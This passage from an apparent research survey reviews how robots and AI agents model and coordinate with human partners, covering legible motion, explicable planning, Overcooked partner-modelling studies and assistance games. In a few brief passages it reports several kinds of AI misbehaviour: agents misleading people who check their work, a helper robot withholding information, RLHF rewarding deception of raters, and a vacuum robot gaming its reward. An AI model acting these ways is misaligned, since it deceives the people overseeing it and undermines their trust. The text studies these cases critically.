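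*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites studies in which legible motion improved people's comfort, trust and sense of safety. In the tea experiment, people felt equally safe with legible and predictable reaches.

### Staying close to the plan a person expects

The same problem arises with whole plans. In *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016) give the example of an autonomous car that changes lanes with sharp, precisely calculated moves. These may be the best moves for a car with superior sensors and steering, but a passenger who assumes the car has only human abilities will think it reckless.

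In explicable planning, the robot uses both its own model of what it can do and an estimate of the person's model of it. From the person's model, it works out the plan they expect, π_H. It then looks for a plan π that achieves the goal with the lowest total of

c(π) + δ(π, π_H)

Here c is the plan's cost and δ is its distance from the expected plan. One simple measure of distance is the proportion of distinct actions across the two plans that appear in only one of them. Suppose the person expects the robot to pick up the plates, walk round the table and put the plates down. The robot could reach over the person's shoulder instead of walking round. The plans contain four distinct actions and share two, so the distance is 0.5. If the plan with the reach costs 7 and the expected plan costs 7.4, adding the distances gives totals of 7.5 and 7.4, so the robot should walk round. If the expected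 plan cost 8, the robot should reach over.

Kulkarni and colleagues learn the distance function from people, who mark each action in a set of sample plans as explicable or not. A regression then predicts the proportion of explicable actions in a plan from three measures of how it differs from the plan people expect. The planner has to keep searching after it finds a plan that works, because a single action can raise or lower this proportion. For example, a car might turn left into a parking space, park, and then switch on its left indicator, which would make no sense to other drivers. The robot can't always follow the expected plan, since that plan may be very inefficient or impossible for it.

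Understanding an action is also different from predicting it. Someone may understand why a robot is wiping the counter without having expected it to do that next. *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (2015) scores a plan separately on how well people can connect its actions to tasks and how well they can connect those tasks to one another.

People's expectations also change as they watch a robot act. *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) gives the example of a person who sees a robot fly and from then on expects it to fly whenever that would help. So the robot has to plan for the expectations its own actions will create.

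### Changing what the person expects

The robot can also keep its plan and correct the person's model of the robot, an approach called model reconciliation. It looks for the smallest set of facts that, once added to the person's model, would make its plan the best one. Suppose the robot takes the long way to the table. The person thinks the short way takes 5 seconds and the long way 8, so the detour looks like a mistake. But the robot's wheels slip on the wet floor by the sink, so the short way actually takes 12. Telling the person about the slipping is enough to justify the route. The robot's battery may also be low, but it can leave that out because it doesn't affect the choice.

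An explanation interrupts the person but may be needed only once, while an explicable plan can be less efficient every time the robot uses it. If following the expected plan wastes 3 seconds per trip and an explanation takes 10, explaining saves time if the robot makes at least four trips. A robot working beside someone with a hot pan may still do better to behave as expected and explain later.

### When nobody notices the help

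Expectations matter even more when the person hasn't asked for help. *Planning for Proactive Assistance in Environments with Partial Observability* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2021) describes a commander who has to find a medical kit but can't see into the rooms on her floor. A robot knows where the kit is and moves it to room E. If the commander doesn't realise this, she may still search every room, in which case the robot hasn't helped her.

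The researchers' planner therefore credits the robot with a saving only if the commander's own beliefs would lead her to the shorter plan. It minimises

α × k + (1 − α) × Δ

where k is the number of steps the robot takes before she starts, and Δ is the change in her cost, which must be negative. A higher α gives more weight to her waiting time. In one simulated problem, her cost without help was 15. With α = 0.2, it fell to 3, in a joint plan of 14 steps. With α = 0.8, the joint plan took only 8 steps, but her cost fell only to 5.

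Two user studies compared pairs of illustrated scenarios that differed in one action by the robot. The table shows how many participants thought the robot was helping the commander.

| Extra action | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Showing her what is in its wagon | 6 of 31 | 25 of 31 |
| Telling her that rooms A to D are empty | 6 of 27 | 24 of 27 |

Participants also rated the commander's task as much easier when the robot took the extra action. However, they only read about the robot, and "assisting" was one of the answers they could choose. Each participant saw both versions, which probably made the difference more obvious. The planner also assumes the commander is paying attention, but a busy person might not notice the wagon.

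In this situation, unlike in the two-cups example, the robot can't rely on the person seeing its whole path. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes a broader form of legible planning, in which the robot models what the person can observe and chooses a plan that leaves at most a fixed number of goals consistent with those observations.

### What people expect of an AI partner

In question-answering experiments, people who repeatedly judged a teammate's performance expected AI agents to do significantly better on average than other people, and to vary less across types of problem. An agent that is excellent at some tasks and poor at others will therefore surprise people even if its average is high, and they may trust it on tasks it does poorly.

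*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) investigated whether people who are better at modelling an AI also work better with it. The data came from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B, both far weaker than current models. People working alone got 55.5% right. Working with GPT-4o raised performance by an estimated 24 percentage points and working with Llama by 16, even though Llama alone scored only 39%. The best solo performers were not always the best with AI, and the correlation between the two abilities was only 0.34.

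The researchers had language models score each person's prompts for signs that the person was considering what the AI knew and could do (theory of mind). People with higher scores did better when working with the AI, but not reliably better when working alone. The estimated difference between the score's effect on performance with the AI and its effect on performance alone was 0.65 in log-odds, with a 95% credible interval from 0.02 to 1.26, which only just excludes zero. Changes in a person's score from one question to the next also predicted the quality of the AI's responses.

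This is weak evidence that modelling the AI causes better results, because the study was observational and took its scores from the prompts themselves. A clear prompt could earn a high score and produce a good response even if its writer hadn't considered what the AI knew. The association became stronger when the researchers controlled for features such as prompt length and readability, which counts somewhat against this explanation. But the automated scores agreed only moderately with human ratings.

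### Do people perform better with an agent that models them?

In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), 68 people made burgers with an AI agent in a kitchen based on Overcooked. Each person played three games with each of two versions of the agent. In one version, GPT-4o mini wrote a short description of the person's habits and plans every 75 steps, and the agent used it to adjust its strategy. The other version had the same game history but no description. The table shows average scores from each person's best game with each version.

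| Who could send messages | Without partner model | With partner model |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 163.8 | 165.0 |
| Only the agent | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Only the person | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Neither | 177.2 | 180.8 |

The partner model made no significant difference to the score, but people felt that the agent with it understood them slightly better, by 0.34 standard deviations. Participants mostly judged the agent's understanding from its behaviour, such as whether it did jobs that complemented theirs. Most of those who could send messages sent fewer than one per game and said that messaging added to their workload.

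The partner model had looked more useful in an earlier test with a scripted partner, where the agent averaged 136 points with the model and 115.5 without it. But each average came from only ten games, and the difference is about 1.6 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. Unlike the script, people can also adapt to the agent, so they may compensate when it doesn't model them, which would leave less for the partner model to improve.

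*Facilitating Human-AI Coordination through Computational Theory of Mind* (Seow, Heidari and Gonzalez, 2025) reports a similar gap between simulations and people. It uses level-k reasoning, a theory of how deeply players think about one another. A level-0 player acts at random. In this study, a level-1 agent learned which of its own choices worked well and ignored its partner. A level-2 agent assumed its partner was at level 1, predicted the partner's choice and responded to it.

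In the task, a medic and a firefighter each chose one of two rooms in a burning building without communicating. In some trials they did best together, because the firefighter could suppress the fire while the medic worked. In others they did best apart, because neither room held many victims. In the rest, one room was the better choice whatever the partner did. Simulated pairs at different levels outperformed pairs at the same level, especially when they needed to split up.

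The researchers then paired people with four kinds of agent and analysed the results of 194 participants. The average payoffs, scaled from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible), were as follows.

| Agent | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.54 |
| Level 1 | 0.65 |
| Level 2 | 0.64 |
| Optimal | 0.86 |

The level-2 agent had no advantage, probably because its model of people was poor. The model matched at most 65% of participants' choices, while guessing would match half. After the researchers fitted it to each participant, it matched 80%. They then replayed the participants' recorded choices with the fitted agents, and the level-2 agent regained some advantage in the trials that required splitting up. But they had fitted the model to those same choices, and participants could not react to the new agents in a replay.

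The experiment also tested only half of the problem. Participants couldn't see their partner's choices, so they had little basis for forming expectations about them. The level-2 agent assumed that the person ignored it, so it had no second-order model.

### Predictable behaviour can still be bad behaviour

In the two-cups example, the predictable reach was also the most efficient, because the observer expected efficiency. A predictable motion may be less efficient when the person misjudges what the robot can do, as the passenger misjudges the car. Whether predictability is worth the lost efficiency depends on how the person will use the prediction. Moving predictably may prevent a collision in a shared kitchen, but it achieves nothing if the robot is working alone in another room. The same applies to legible motion, which helped in the tea experiment only when the cups were close together.

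None of these measures shows whether the agent is doing the right thing. A robot that throws away the leftovers every evening is predictable even if the person wants to keep them, and its movements can be legible when it is reaching for the wrong bin. Explicable planning can also make a robot follow a person's mistaken expectations. If the person expects the robot to put a hot pan on a plastic worktop, using a trivet moves the robot's plan further from the expected one. The planner will use a trivet only if its objective also penalizes the damage the pan would do.

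An agent that can predict what a person will infer can also mislead them. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) covers how a robot can move to reveal its goal to several observers or hide it from them. The risk is greater when the person is checking the agent's work, since the agent may be able to anticipate what they will believe.

A robot can hide important information from a person even when its plan is meant to help. In the proactive-assistance study where the robot said which rooms were empty, the commander's goal was to find all the medical kits on the floor. The robot collected two kits, left one in room E and took the other away. Kulkarni and colleagues describe this as hiding unnecessary complexity, and most participants recognised it as help. This shortened the commander's search, but the robot never told her about the second kit.

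## Learning partner models from play and recorded behaviour

Most of the agents described so far rely on assumptions that researchers wrote by hand, such as a list of possible goals or a formula for how reliably people act. An agent can instead learn what partners are like by practising with them or by studying recordings of people.

Researchers mostly test learned partner models in Overcooked, the soup-making game from earlier experiments. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version for research. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, then plate and serve the soup, which earns the team 20 points. This version has five small kitchens, including Coordination Ring, where the cooks have to circle a central counter, and Forced Coordination, where neither can serve a soup without the other.

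### Why practising with a copy is not enough

In self-play, an agent practises with copies of itself. This produced programs that beat human experts at Go, but it works much less well when the other player is a partner, because a partner's unexpected mistakes hurt both players, whereas an opponent's help the agent.

Suppose two cooks serve 10 soups if they circle the counter in the same direction, and 2 if they keep meeting head-on. An agent trained in self-play settles on one direction, say clockwise, and always scores 10 because its copy goes the same way. If people are equally likely to go either way, the agent averages 6 with them. It could score 9 by waiting for the person to move and then following. But self-play gives it no reason to learn this, since moving without waiting already earns 10.

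Such an arbitrary rule is called a convention, and self-play can produce very obscure ones. Carroll and colleagues cite agents trained on the cooperative card game Hanabi that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that a player's newest card was playable. In the Coordination Ring kitchen, their own self-play agents usually expected movement in one direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. In another kitchen, the agent used only the top pot and stood waiting for soup from it while the person filled the bottom one.

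### Imitating recorded play

Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen. They then used behaviour cloning, which trains a network to predict a player's next action from features of the situation, such as the distance to the nearest onion. They used the clone as a simulated partner for a new agent, which learned by trial and error to score well with it. The agent doesn't consult the clone during a game, so whatever it has learned about people is implicit in its policy.

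The researchers made a second clone from recordings they had held back and used it as the test partner. Self-play agents did far worse with this clone than with copies of themselves, and the agent trained with the first clone did much better with it. Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each person with only one type of agent. The agent trained with the clone scored higher than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about as high as the best of them in the other two. The advantage was smaller than in simulation, probably because people learned to adapt to the self-play agents, which a clone can't do.

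The method depends on how good the clone is. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where the efficient strategy is to pass onions across a counter, the clone predicted people badly and the agent trained with it gained less. A planning program that treated the clone as an exact model of its partner sometimes got stuck in loops when it met the other clone. A clone also doesn't learn during a game, so the agent never practises with somebody who is adapting to it. (The choice of simulated human matters for assistance games too, as later work on an assistant called AssistanceZero shows.)

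### Training with a varied population

Recordings are expensive to collect, and Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, found a way to do without them. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, first trains 32 agents separately in self-play, so that they arrive at different conventions. It saves each agent at the start of training, halfway to its final score and at the end, which gives 96 partners of varying skill. A new agent then learns to play with all of them while they stay fixed. If S(π, p) is the average score of policy π with partner p, self-play maximises S(π, π), whereas this method maximises

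average of S(π, p) over all partners p in the pool

In the central-counter example, when the pool contains some partners who go clockwise and some who go counterclockwise, following the partner is worth 9 and always going clockwise is worth 6, so the agent learns to follow. The half-trained partners made a large difference. The table shows the average number of soups delivered with and without them.

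| Test partner | Trained with partners of all skill levels | Trained with finished partners only |
|---|---|---|
| Clone of human players | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

In a study with 114 people, Fictitious Co-Play scored higher than both self-play and an agent trained with a model that imitated human players, and people preferred it as a partner. The imitation model learned from only half of the five games recorded per kitchen, so this approach might do better with more data.

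The pool of training partners has to include the ways people vary, and separate self-play runs don't guarantee this. In a version of the game with both onions and tomatoes, every agent in the pool learns to make onion soup because it takes fewer moves. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who prefers tomatoes. The agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play, which never trained with such a partner, spoils this person's tomato soup. The paper proposes adding partners with different preferences to the pool, even if those preferences lower the score.

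Other successors look for more varied conventions. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) introduced CoMeDi, which builds its pool from conventions that work badly with one another. In a user study in Coordination Ring, people paired with CoMeDi scored higher than the average for people paired with an expert human. The convention from ordinary self-play suited about half the situations in which the choice of convention mattered, so an agent that knew only that convention would have been unprepared for the rest.

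### Conventions or unfamiliar situations?

Self-play agents may also fail with strangers simply because a stranger's actions lead to situations the agents have never seen. If a partner leaves a plate in an odd place, for example, the agent may do something useless even though the situation doesn't depend on any convention. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *OvercookedV2* by starting training games from positions that had come up when separately trained agents played together. Each agent still practised only with itself. The table compares its scores when paired with its own copy and with separately trained agents.

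| Kitchen | Ordinary: copy | Ordinary: stranger | Varied starts: copy | Varied starts: stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In the other two kitchens, ordinary self-play agents already did as well with partners they had not trained with as with copies of themselves. Gessler and colleagues conclude that most failures in Overcooked come from unfamiliar situations. That holds for Forced Coordination, but in Coordination Ring, 60% of the gap remained. The unusual starting positions came from the same group of agents that later served as test partners, and a person would produce different ones.

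Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that training an agent in many different kitchens might force it to learn more general ways of coordinating. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, using a program that generates solvable kitchens. Their agent trained only through self-play, and never in the five standard kitchens. Eighty people then played with it and with several other agents in one of two kitchens, Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit.

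The agent trained in many kitchens outscored Fictitious Co-Play, which had trained in the test kitchens. It scored lower than E3T, a self-play method that adds randomness to the practice partner and trains a network to predict the partner's actions. E3T had also trained in the test kitchens, and it scored nothing in 100 new ones. Despite the agent's lower score, people rated it as more adaptive and less frustrating than E3T, and it collided with them less often. Getting out of a partner's way seems useful in almost any kitchen, whoever the partner is, and requires little knowledge of them beyond where they are heading.

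### Predicting a stranger from a few observations

An agent can also learn to predict partners directly. In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a network called ToMnet on recordings of many simulated agents moving around small grid worlds. One part of the network summarises an agent's behaviour in past episodes, another summarises the current episode, and a third predicts what the agent will do next.

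The network trains on many agents, so it learns which behaviours tend to go together. Suppose 90% of the recorded cooks who started walking clockwise kept going that way. After a new cook takes one clockwise step, the network can predict another with probability 0.9. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) write in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* that such networks become more accurate after a few time steps and can infer an agent's false beliefs when that agent sees only part of its surroundings.

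The accuracy of these predictions depends on how closely the new partner resembles the agents in the recordings. ToMnet also only observed other agents, so a robot that used it would still need a way to choose a good action based on a prediction such as "the person will probably go clockwise".

### Partner models that emerge from reward alone

Training an agent on the task can produce both the prediction and the action. Mon-Williams and colleagues rewarded the agent that told its partner which job to do for finished soup and, early in training, for steps towards it, but never for modelling its partner. As described earlier, they could still read the partner's speed at each job from its memory. (Researchers use similar methods to look for representations of users inside language models.)

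Some partners in the tests were faster or slower than any in training, so the agent had not simply memorised a set of partners. Compared with agents that had no memory or had practised with only one partner, it more consistently gave each partner the job that partner was faster at. This is better evidence of a working partner model than the memory readings, because a network can carry information it never uses.

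In a further experiment, the agent could not see its partner. It knew only its own position and direction, what it was holding and what was in its own square. The partners ranged from reliable to almost random. Agents that had practised with varied partners made an average of 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for agents that had practised with one partner and 1.08 for agents without a memory. The agent could presumably tell how its partner was doing from effects such as whether the soup was ready when the agent reached the pot.

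The representation was much weaker in agents that couldn't assign jobs. The agent that could assign them had a special action that always switched the partner from one job to the other, whereas a person can refuse or misunderstand. In the test where the partner changed halfway through, the agent had also practised with such changes in about half its training episodes. The experiments show that a partner model can emerge when training makes one useful, but they don't show whether ordinary cooperation with people would also lead an agent to develop one.

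### Identifying a strategy and switching to match

An agent trained with a large pool of partners may learn a compromise that works tolerably with everyone instead of adapting to each one. Ni and colleagues illustrate this with a 16-round game. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals. Bob earns 1 for guessing the number, loses 1 for a wrong guess and gets 0 for passing, and then learns the true number. Different Alices use different codes. A Bob who ignores earlier rounds can't expect to score better than 0, which he gets by passing every time. If Alice uses a different signal for each number and never passes herself, a Bob who remembers earlier rounds can pass the first time he sees each of three signals, work out the fourth by elimination, and guess correctly in every other round. He passes at most three times, so he scores at least 13.

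In principle, training a single Bob with many Alices could produce this strategy. In the experiment, a single Bob did about as well as the researchers' method with a small pool, but fell behind as the pool grew. Their method replaces the single agent with several specialists and a way to choose between them. It begins by grouping the partners in the pool by how well they play together:

similarity(A, B) = (score of A with B + score of B with A) / (score of A with its own partner + score of B with its own partner)

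Suppose A and B each score 200 with their own partners. If they score 180 after swapping partners, their similarity is 0.9, and they probably belong in the same group. If they score 40, their similarity is 0.2. For each group, the method trains one specialist and a network that predicts a partner's intentions, such as picking up an onion or delivering a dish. It also trains a general network to predict intentions across all groups.

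During a game, the agent chooses the specialist whose group's predictions have the smallest total distance from the general network's predictions, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence and added up over time. For example, if the general network gives a 0.8 probability that the partner intends to fetch an onion, a group's network that gives 0.7 is at a distance of 0.03, while one that gives 0.2 is at a distance of 0.83.

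This method matched or beat a single agent trained with the whole pool in six of seven Overcooked kitchens, and in all seven when the players could see only part of the kitchen. Its advantage in the Counter Circuit kitchen grew as the pool expanded from 5 partners to 75. It did about as well when the networks predicted 6 simple movements and button presses as when they predicted 44 kinds of intention, so the gain seems to come from recognising a style of play, and much less from understanding what the partner is trying to achieve. All the partners were programs. The method can only choose from the specialists it has, so a person who changes strategy or mixes two may not fit any of the groups.

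### Modelling a person in real time

Language models can infer a partner's intentions without a pool of practice partners, but the larger ones are slow, and in Overcooked soup may burn while the model is still reasoning. *DPMT* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between two models, inspired by the psychological theory that people have quick, intuitive thinking and slower deliberation. A large model, GPT-4o, uses the partner's recent behaviour to infer first what they know about the recipes and orders, then their style of play, and finally what they intend to do now and later. A smaller, faster model uses the latest available inferences to choose the agent's next task from a list of 21. The two run in parallel, so the agent doesn't have to wait for GPT-4o to finish before acting.

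In the first experiment, a human player followed a fixed strategy. The table gives average scores over five games in each kitchen. HLAgent is an earlier language-model agent for the same game.

| Agent | Ring | Bottleneck | Quick |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPMT | 121 | 101 | 104 |
| DPMT without the partner model | 44 | 23 | 9 |
| HLAgent | 99 | 60 | 87 |

A person following a script is much like a simulated partner, but in the second experiment 30 people played however they liked. DPMT again had the highest average score in every kitchen. The players rated it just above 4 out of 5, compared with about 3 for HLAgent and about 2 for DPMT without the partner model.

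The partner model probably accounts for less of this difference than the table suggests. It makes up the entire slow system, so removing it seems also to remove the more capable language model, leaving only the weaker one to choose actions. That would explain why the reduced version did so much worse than HLAgent. Removing one stage of the reasoning at a time gives a fairer comparison. Each removal lowered the score, and leaving out intentions lowered it most in the Quick kitchen. Li and colleagues ran this test only with the scripted player.

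### What has worked with real people since 2025

The experiments by Gessler, Mon-Williams and Ni and their colleagues used only simulated partners. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) trained agents with varied and deliberately imperfect partners, then tested them with both clones and 40 real people. Scores were generally lower with humans than between AI agents, which the researchers attribute to differences in people's experience of the game.

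The most extensive recent comparison comes from Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. Their method, CECP, trains an agent with varied partners and in varied kitchens at once. It also trains the agent to predict the next state of the game, by subtracting a penalty from its score:

objective = average score − λ × prediction error

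The agent predicts the next state from its memory of the game so far and the action it is about to take. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about what the partner will do, so the agent has to learn about the partner to predict well. The weight λ sets how much this prediction counts.

Seventy-three people played with CECP and five other agents in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, two kitchens CECP had not trained on. CECP scored significantly higher than all five agents, including Fictitious Co-Play, CoMeDi and the earlier agent trained in many kitchens. People also rated it as more adaptive and less frustrating. It predicted their movements better than chance, and its internal estimate of their skill loosely matched how experienced they said they were.

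In simulation, CECP also acted on that estimate. In one situation, it tended to put its onion in the nearest pot when its partner was skilled, apparently predicting that the partner would bring an onion too. With a weaker partner, it went to the pot that needed only one more onion, so that at least one soup would start cooking.

| Study | People | Main result with people |
|---|---|---|
| Jha and colleagues | 80 | Practice in many kitchens beat practice with many partners, but scored below a method that predicts the partner's actions |
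| Li and colleagues | 30 | An explicit partner model scored highest, though removing it also weakened the agent in other ways |
| *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* | 40 | Imperfect practice partners helped, but people scored lower than AI partners |
| Zhang and colleagues | 73 | Varied kitchens and partners, combined with prediction, beat five rivals |

### Do explicit partner models beat general adaptability?

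The success of E3T and CECP suggests that training an agent to predict its partner helps. Removing prediction from CECP clearly lowered its scores with unfamiliar AI agents, but the researchers didn't test that reduced version with people. People did better with CECP than with the earlier agent trained in many kitchens, but that agent lacked both prediction and varied partners, so either could explain the difference. CECP's memory also captured broad skill more than particular intentions, so it is still quite different from the explicit models of goals and beliefs in earlier sections.

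However, agents with no separate partner model have done well with people, first after training with varied partners and later after training in varied kitchens. In two experiments described earlier, one with burger-making and one with a burning building, explicit partner models brought no significant improvement when people played. The burger experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of the partner model, since the two versions of the agent differed only in that respect.

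The two approaches overlap, because an agent that adapts well must respond to something about its partner. In a game like Alice and Bob's, where the right response to one partner is wrong for another, no fixed policy works with both. Designers must then choose whether to build the partner model themselves or let training produce it. In many Overcooked kitchens, giving way and keeping the pots full works with nearly everyone, so a detailed partner model adds little.

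A third approach is to have a recent language model write the partner model. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave models two hours to write a program that could play with unfamiliar partners. The models could test each program only with copies of itself, a setting in which self-play usually fails. Some of the games came from OvercookedV2, a harder version of Overcooked by Gessler and colleagues in which players see only part of the kitchen. In one kitchen where partners have to agree on a convention during play, separately written programs by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 218 points with one another, while the best of four earlier methods averaged 23 with separately trained partners.

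The models wrote programs that predict how a partner will respond, signal which convention they will use, and switch if the partner does something else. Nobody told the models to use these methods. Claude Fable 5.1 also invented alternative partners to test its program against. Programs by different language models worked well together too, though models trained on similar text may share assumptions that people don't. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the benchmark's six kitchens, but its programs beat every earlier method in all six, so prior knowledge of the benchmark is unlikely to explain the results.

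Chirra and colleagues also tested the models on Hanabi, where human players often agree on conventions in advance. Without instructions, programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 14.87 when paired with a bot that follows one such set of conventions. With a written description of the conventions, they scored 20.25, close to the 21.05 that the bot scores with a copy of itself. An agent that can read its partner's conventions doesn't have to infer them from play. But the bot never departs from its conventions, and no people took part in any of these tests.

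## Helping while still unsure of the goal

In most of the Overcooked experiments, both players already knew they were making soup, but a household robot often has to start helping before it knows what the person wants. If it waits until it is certain, the person may have almost finished making dinner.

### One reward that only the person knows

An assistance game is a formal model of this situation. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a game between a human H and a robot R, who act in the same world and receive the same reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). Here s is the state, a_H and a_R are the two players' actions, and θ stands for what the person wants. The person knows θ, but the robot starts with only a prior over its possible values, such as soup and salad. The two policies π_H and π_R together earn the joint return

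J(π_H, π_R) = E[Σ γ^(t−1) × R(s_t, a_H, a_R; θ)]

where the sum runs over time steps t and E averages over θ and chance events. The robot's objective never changes, because it always maximises the person's reward, and it gets better at this as it learns what θ is. This differs from copying the person's reward function. A robot that copied it from someone who wants coffee in the morning would try to get coffee for itself.

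An earlier model by Alan Fern and colleagues, the hidden-goal MDP, treats the person as part of the environment. This simplifies the robot's problem, because once the person's policy is fixed, the robot only has to find a best response to it. That problem is an ordinary POMDP in which θ is part of the hidden state and the person's actions are evidence about θ.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead treat the person as a second player, who may behave differently because the robot is watching. They proved that a single POMDP still yields the best pair of policies, and that the robot can base its actions on the current state and its belief about θ. But each step of this POMDP requires choosing a rule for what the person would do under every possible θ, and the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of goals. With three actions and ten goals, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules. *An Efficient,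 Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes this exponential growth by using the fact that the person has full information. The method also works when the person is not perfectly rational.

### Why uncertainty favours caution

Suppose the robot is 90% sure that dinner is soup. Blending the vegetables now would save 5 minutes if it is right and waste 20 if it is wrong. In a minute, the person will take out either stock or lettuce, and the robot will learn whether dinner is soup. The table shows the minutes saved by four options.

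| Robot's next step | If soup | If salad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blend the vegetables now | 5 | −20 | 2.5 |
| Wait and watch | 4 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Ask, which takes half a minute | 4.5 | −0.5 | 4.0 |
| Get the blender out while watching | 5 | −1 | 4.4 |

The best option is the one that helps if dinner is soup and is easy to undo if it isn't. Blending immediately is better than waiting only if the probability of soup is above 0.95. The robot doesn't need a separate rule to make it cautious, because maximising a reward it is unsure about already makes it cautious.

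Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared two ways of acting on such a belief in their gem puzzles. One assistant chose the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals. The other picked a goal at random, in proportion to its probability, and followed the best plan for it. When the quickest route to the likeliest gem would have put another likely gem out of reach, the first assistant kept both reachable, while the second risked putting one out of reach. In one puzzle where CLIPS had inferred the wrong goal, the first assistant failed, while the second sometimes helped because it picked the right goal by chance. The first method also evaluates each action as if the robot will know the goal immediately afterwards, so it assigns no benefit to asking a question.

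*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) analyses games in which the robot learns the true reward after a delay. Until then, the best behaviour balances the expected reward against the ability to pursue a range of possible rewards later. For example, a robot cook following this policy would tend not to use up the last onions before it knew which dishes to make.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed the assistance game as a formal definition of the value alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system pursue what people actually want. People often specify objectives badly. In one of their examples, a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt repeatedly dumps the same dirt and cleans it up again. A robot that is unsure of its objective has a reason to treat a correction as information. (Whether it would also let a person switch it off is a related question.)

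*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) contrasts assistance games with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models to produce responses that human raters prefer. RLHF can reward deception because raters can be fooled. In an assistance game, the reward depends on what the person wants, whether or not they approve of the result.

### When people act in order to teach

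Inverse planning usually assumes that people act as they would if nobody were watching. In an assistance game, acting this way may not be their best policy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ.

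Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person values staples slightly more. Two staples are worth 1.02, and one of each is worth 1.00. If the person makes two staples, the robot concludes that they prefer staples and makes 90, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot concludes that they value the two equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each lowers the value of the person's own output by 0.02 but raises the value of the robot's by 4.1, because it gives the robot better information about the person's preferences.

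The researchers also simulated a human steering a robot around a grid, with 500 randomly chosen rewards. An efficient demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. A demonstrator that chose its path to teach the robot also visited other good areas, and the robot then earned more reward. The researchers expect experienced users to teach this way, so a robot that interprets their actions literally will sometimes misjudge why they acted.

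A robot can interpret a human's actions as possible teaching, which researchers call pragmatic interpretation. Malik and colleagues found that in larger games, the best policies paired a human who teaches with a robot that interprets actions this way, and that this pairing earned the human more reward.

### Games that one action can settle

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify a class of games in which pragmatic interpretation reveals the goal in a single step. In their example, two blocks are already stacked, and the person adds one block before the robot adds another. The goal is either shape A, which needs both new blocks at the side, or shape B, which needs one at the side and one on top.

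A literal robot assumes that the person places blocks as they would when working alone. Somebody building A has to place theirs at the side. Somebody building B can start with either position, and so places it at the side half the time. If the robot's prior probability for A is b, a block at the side raises it to at most

2b / (1 + b)

With b = 0.2, this is 0.33, so the robot still expects B and puts its block on top. If the person puts their block on top instead, the robot puts its own at the side, which also completes B. The person can't get shape A whatever they do. The researchers call this behaviour incorrigible. Greater confidence in the person's rationality doesn't help.

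A person who wants B and anticipates how the robot reasons has a slight reason to place their block on top, because that is less ambiguous. A pragmatic robot accounts for this, so it interprets a block at the side as a signal for A and completes that shape. Teaching the robot takes no extra effort here, since both positions are equally efficient for B.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that if every goal has its own signal and signals carry no penalty, one round of this reasoning gives the best pair of policies for the whole game. Computing them takes time proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions.

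However, the robot's certainty depends on the person teaching as expected. Suppose b = 0.2. If people who want B choose a position at random, the pragmatic robot builds the wrong shape in 40% of games and the literal robot in 20%. If people do teach, the pragmatic robot always builds the right shape, and the literal robot still fails in 20% of games. The researchers acknowledge that others have criticised pragmatic robots for being more sensitive to wrong assumptions. They reply that these robots at least respond more to what the person does. This could help somebody who has learned how the robot interprets their actions, but the researchers tested the method only in calculations on the block example, without human participants.

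### What can be guaranteed efficiently

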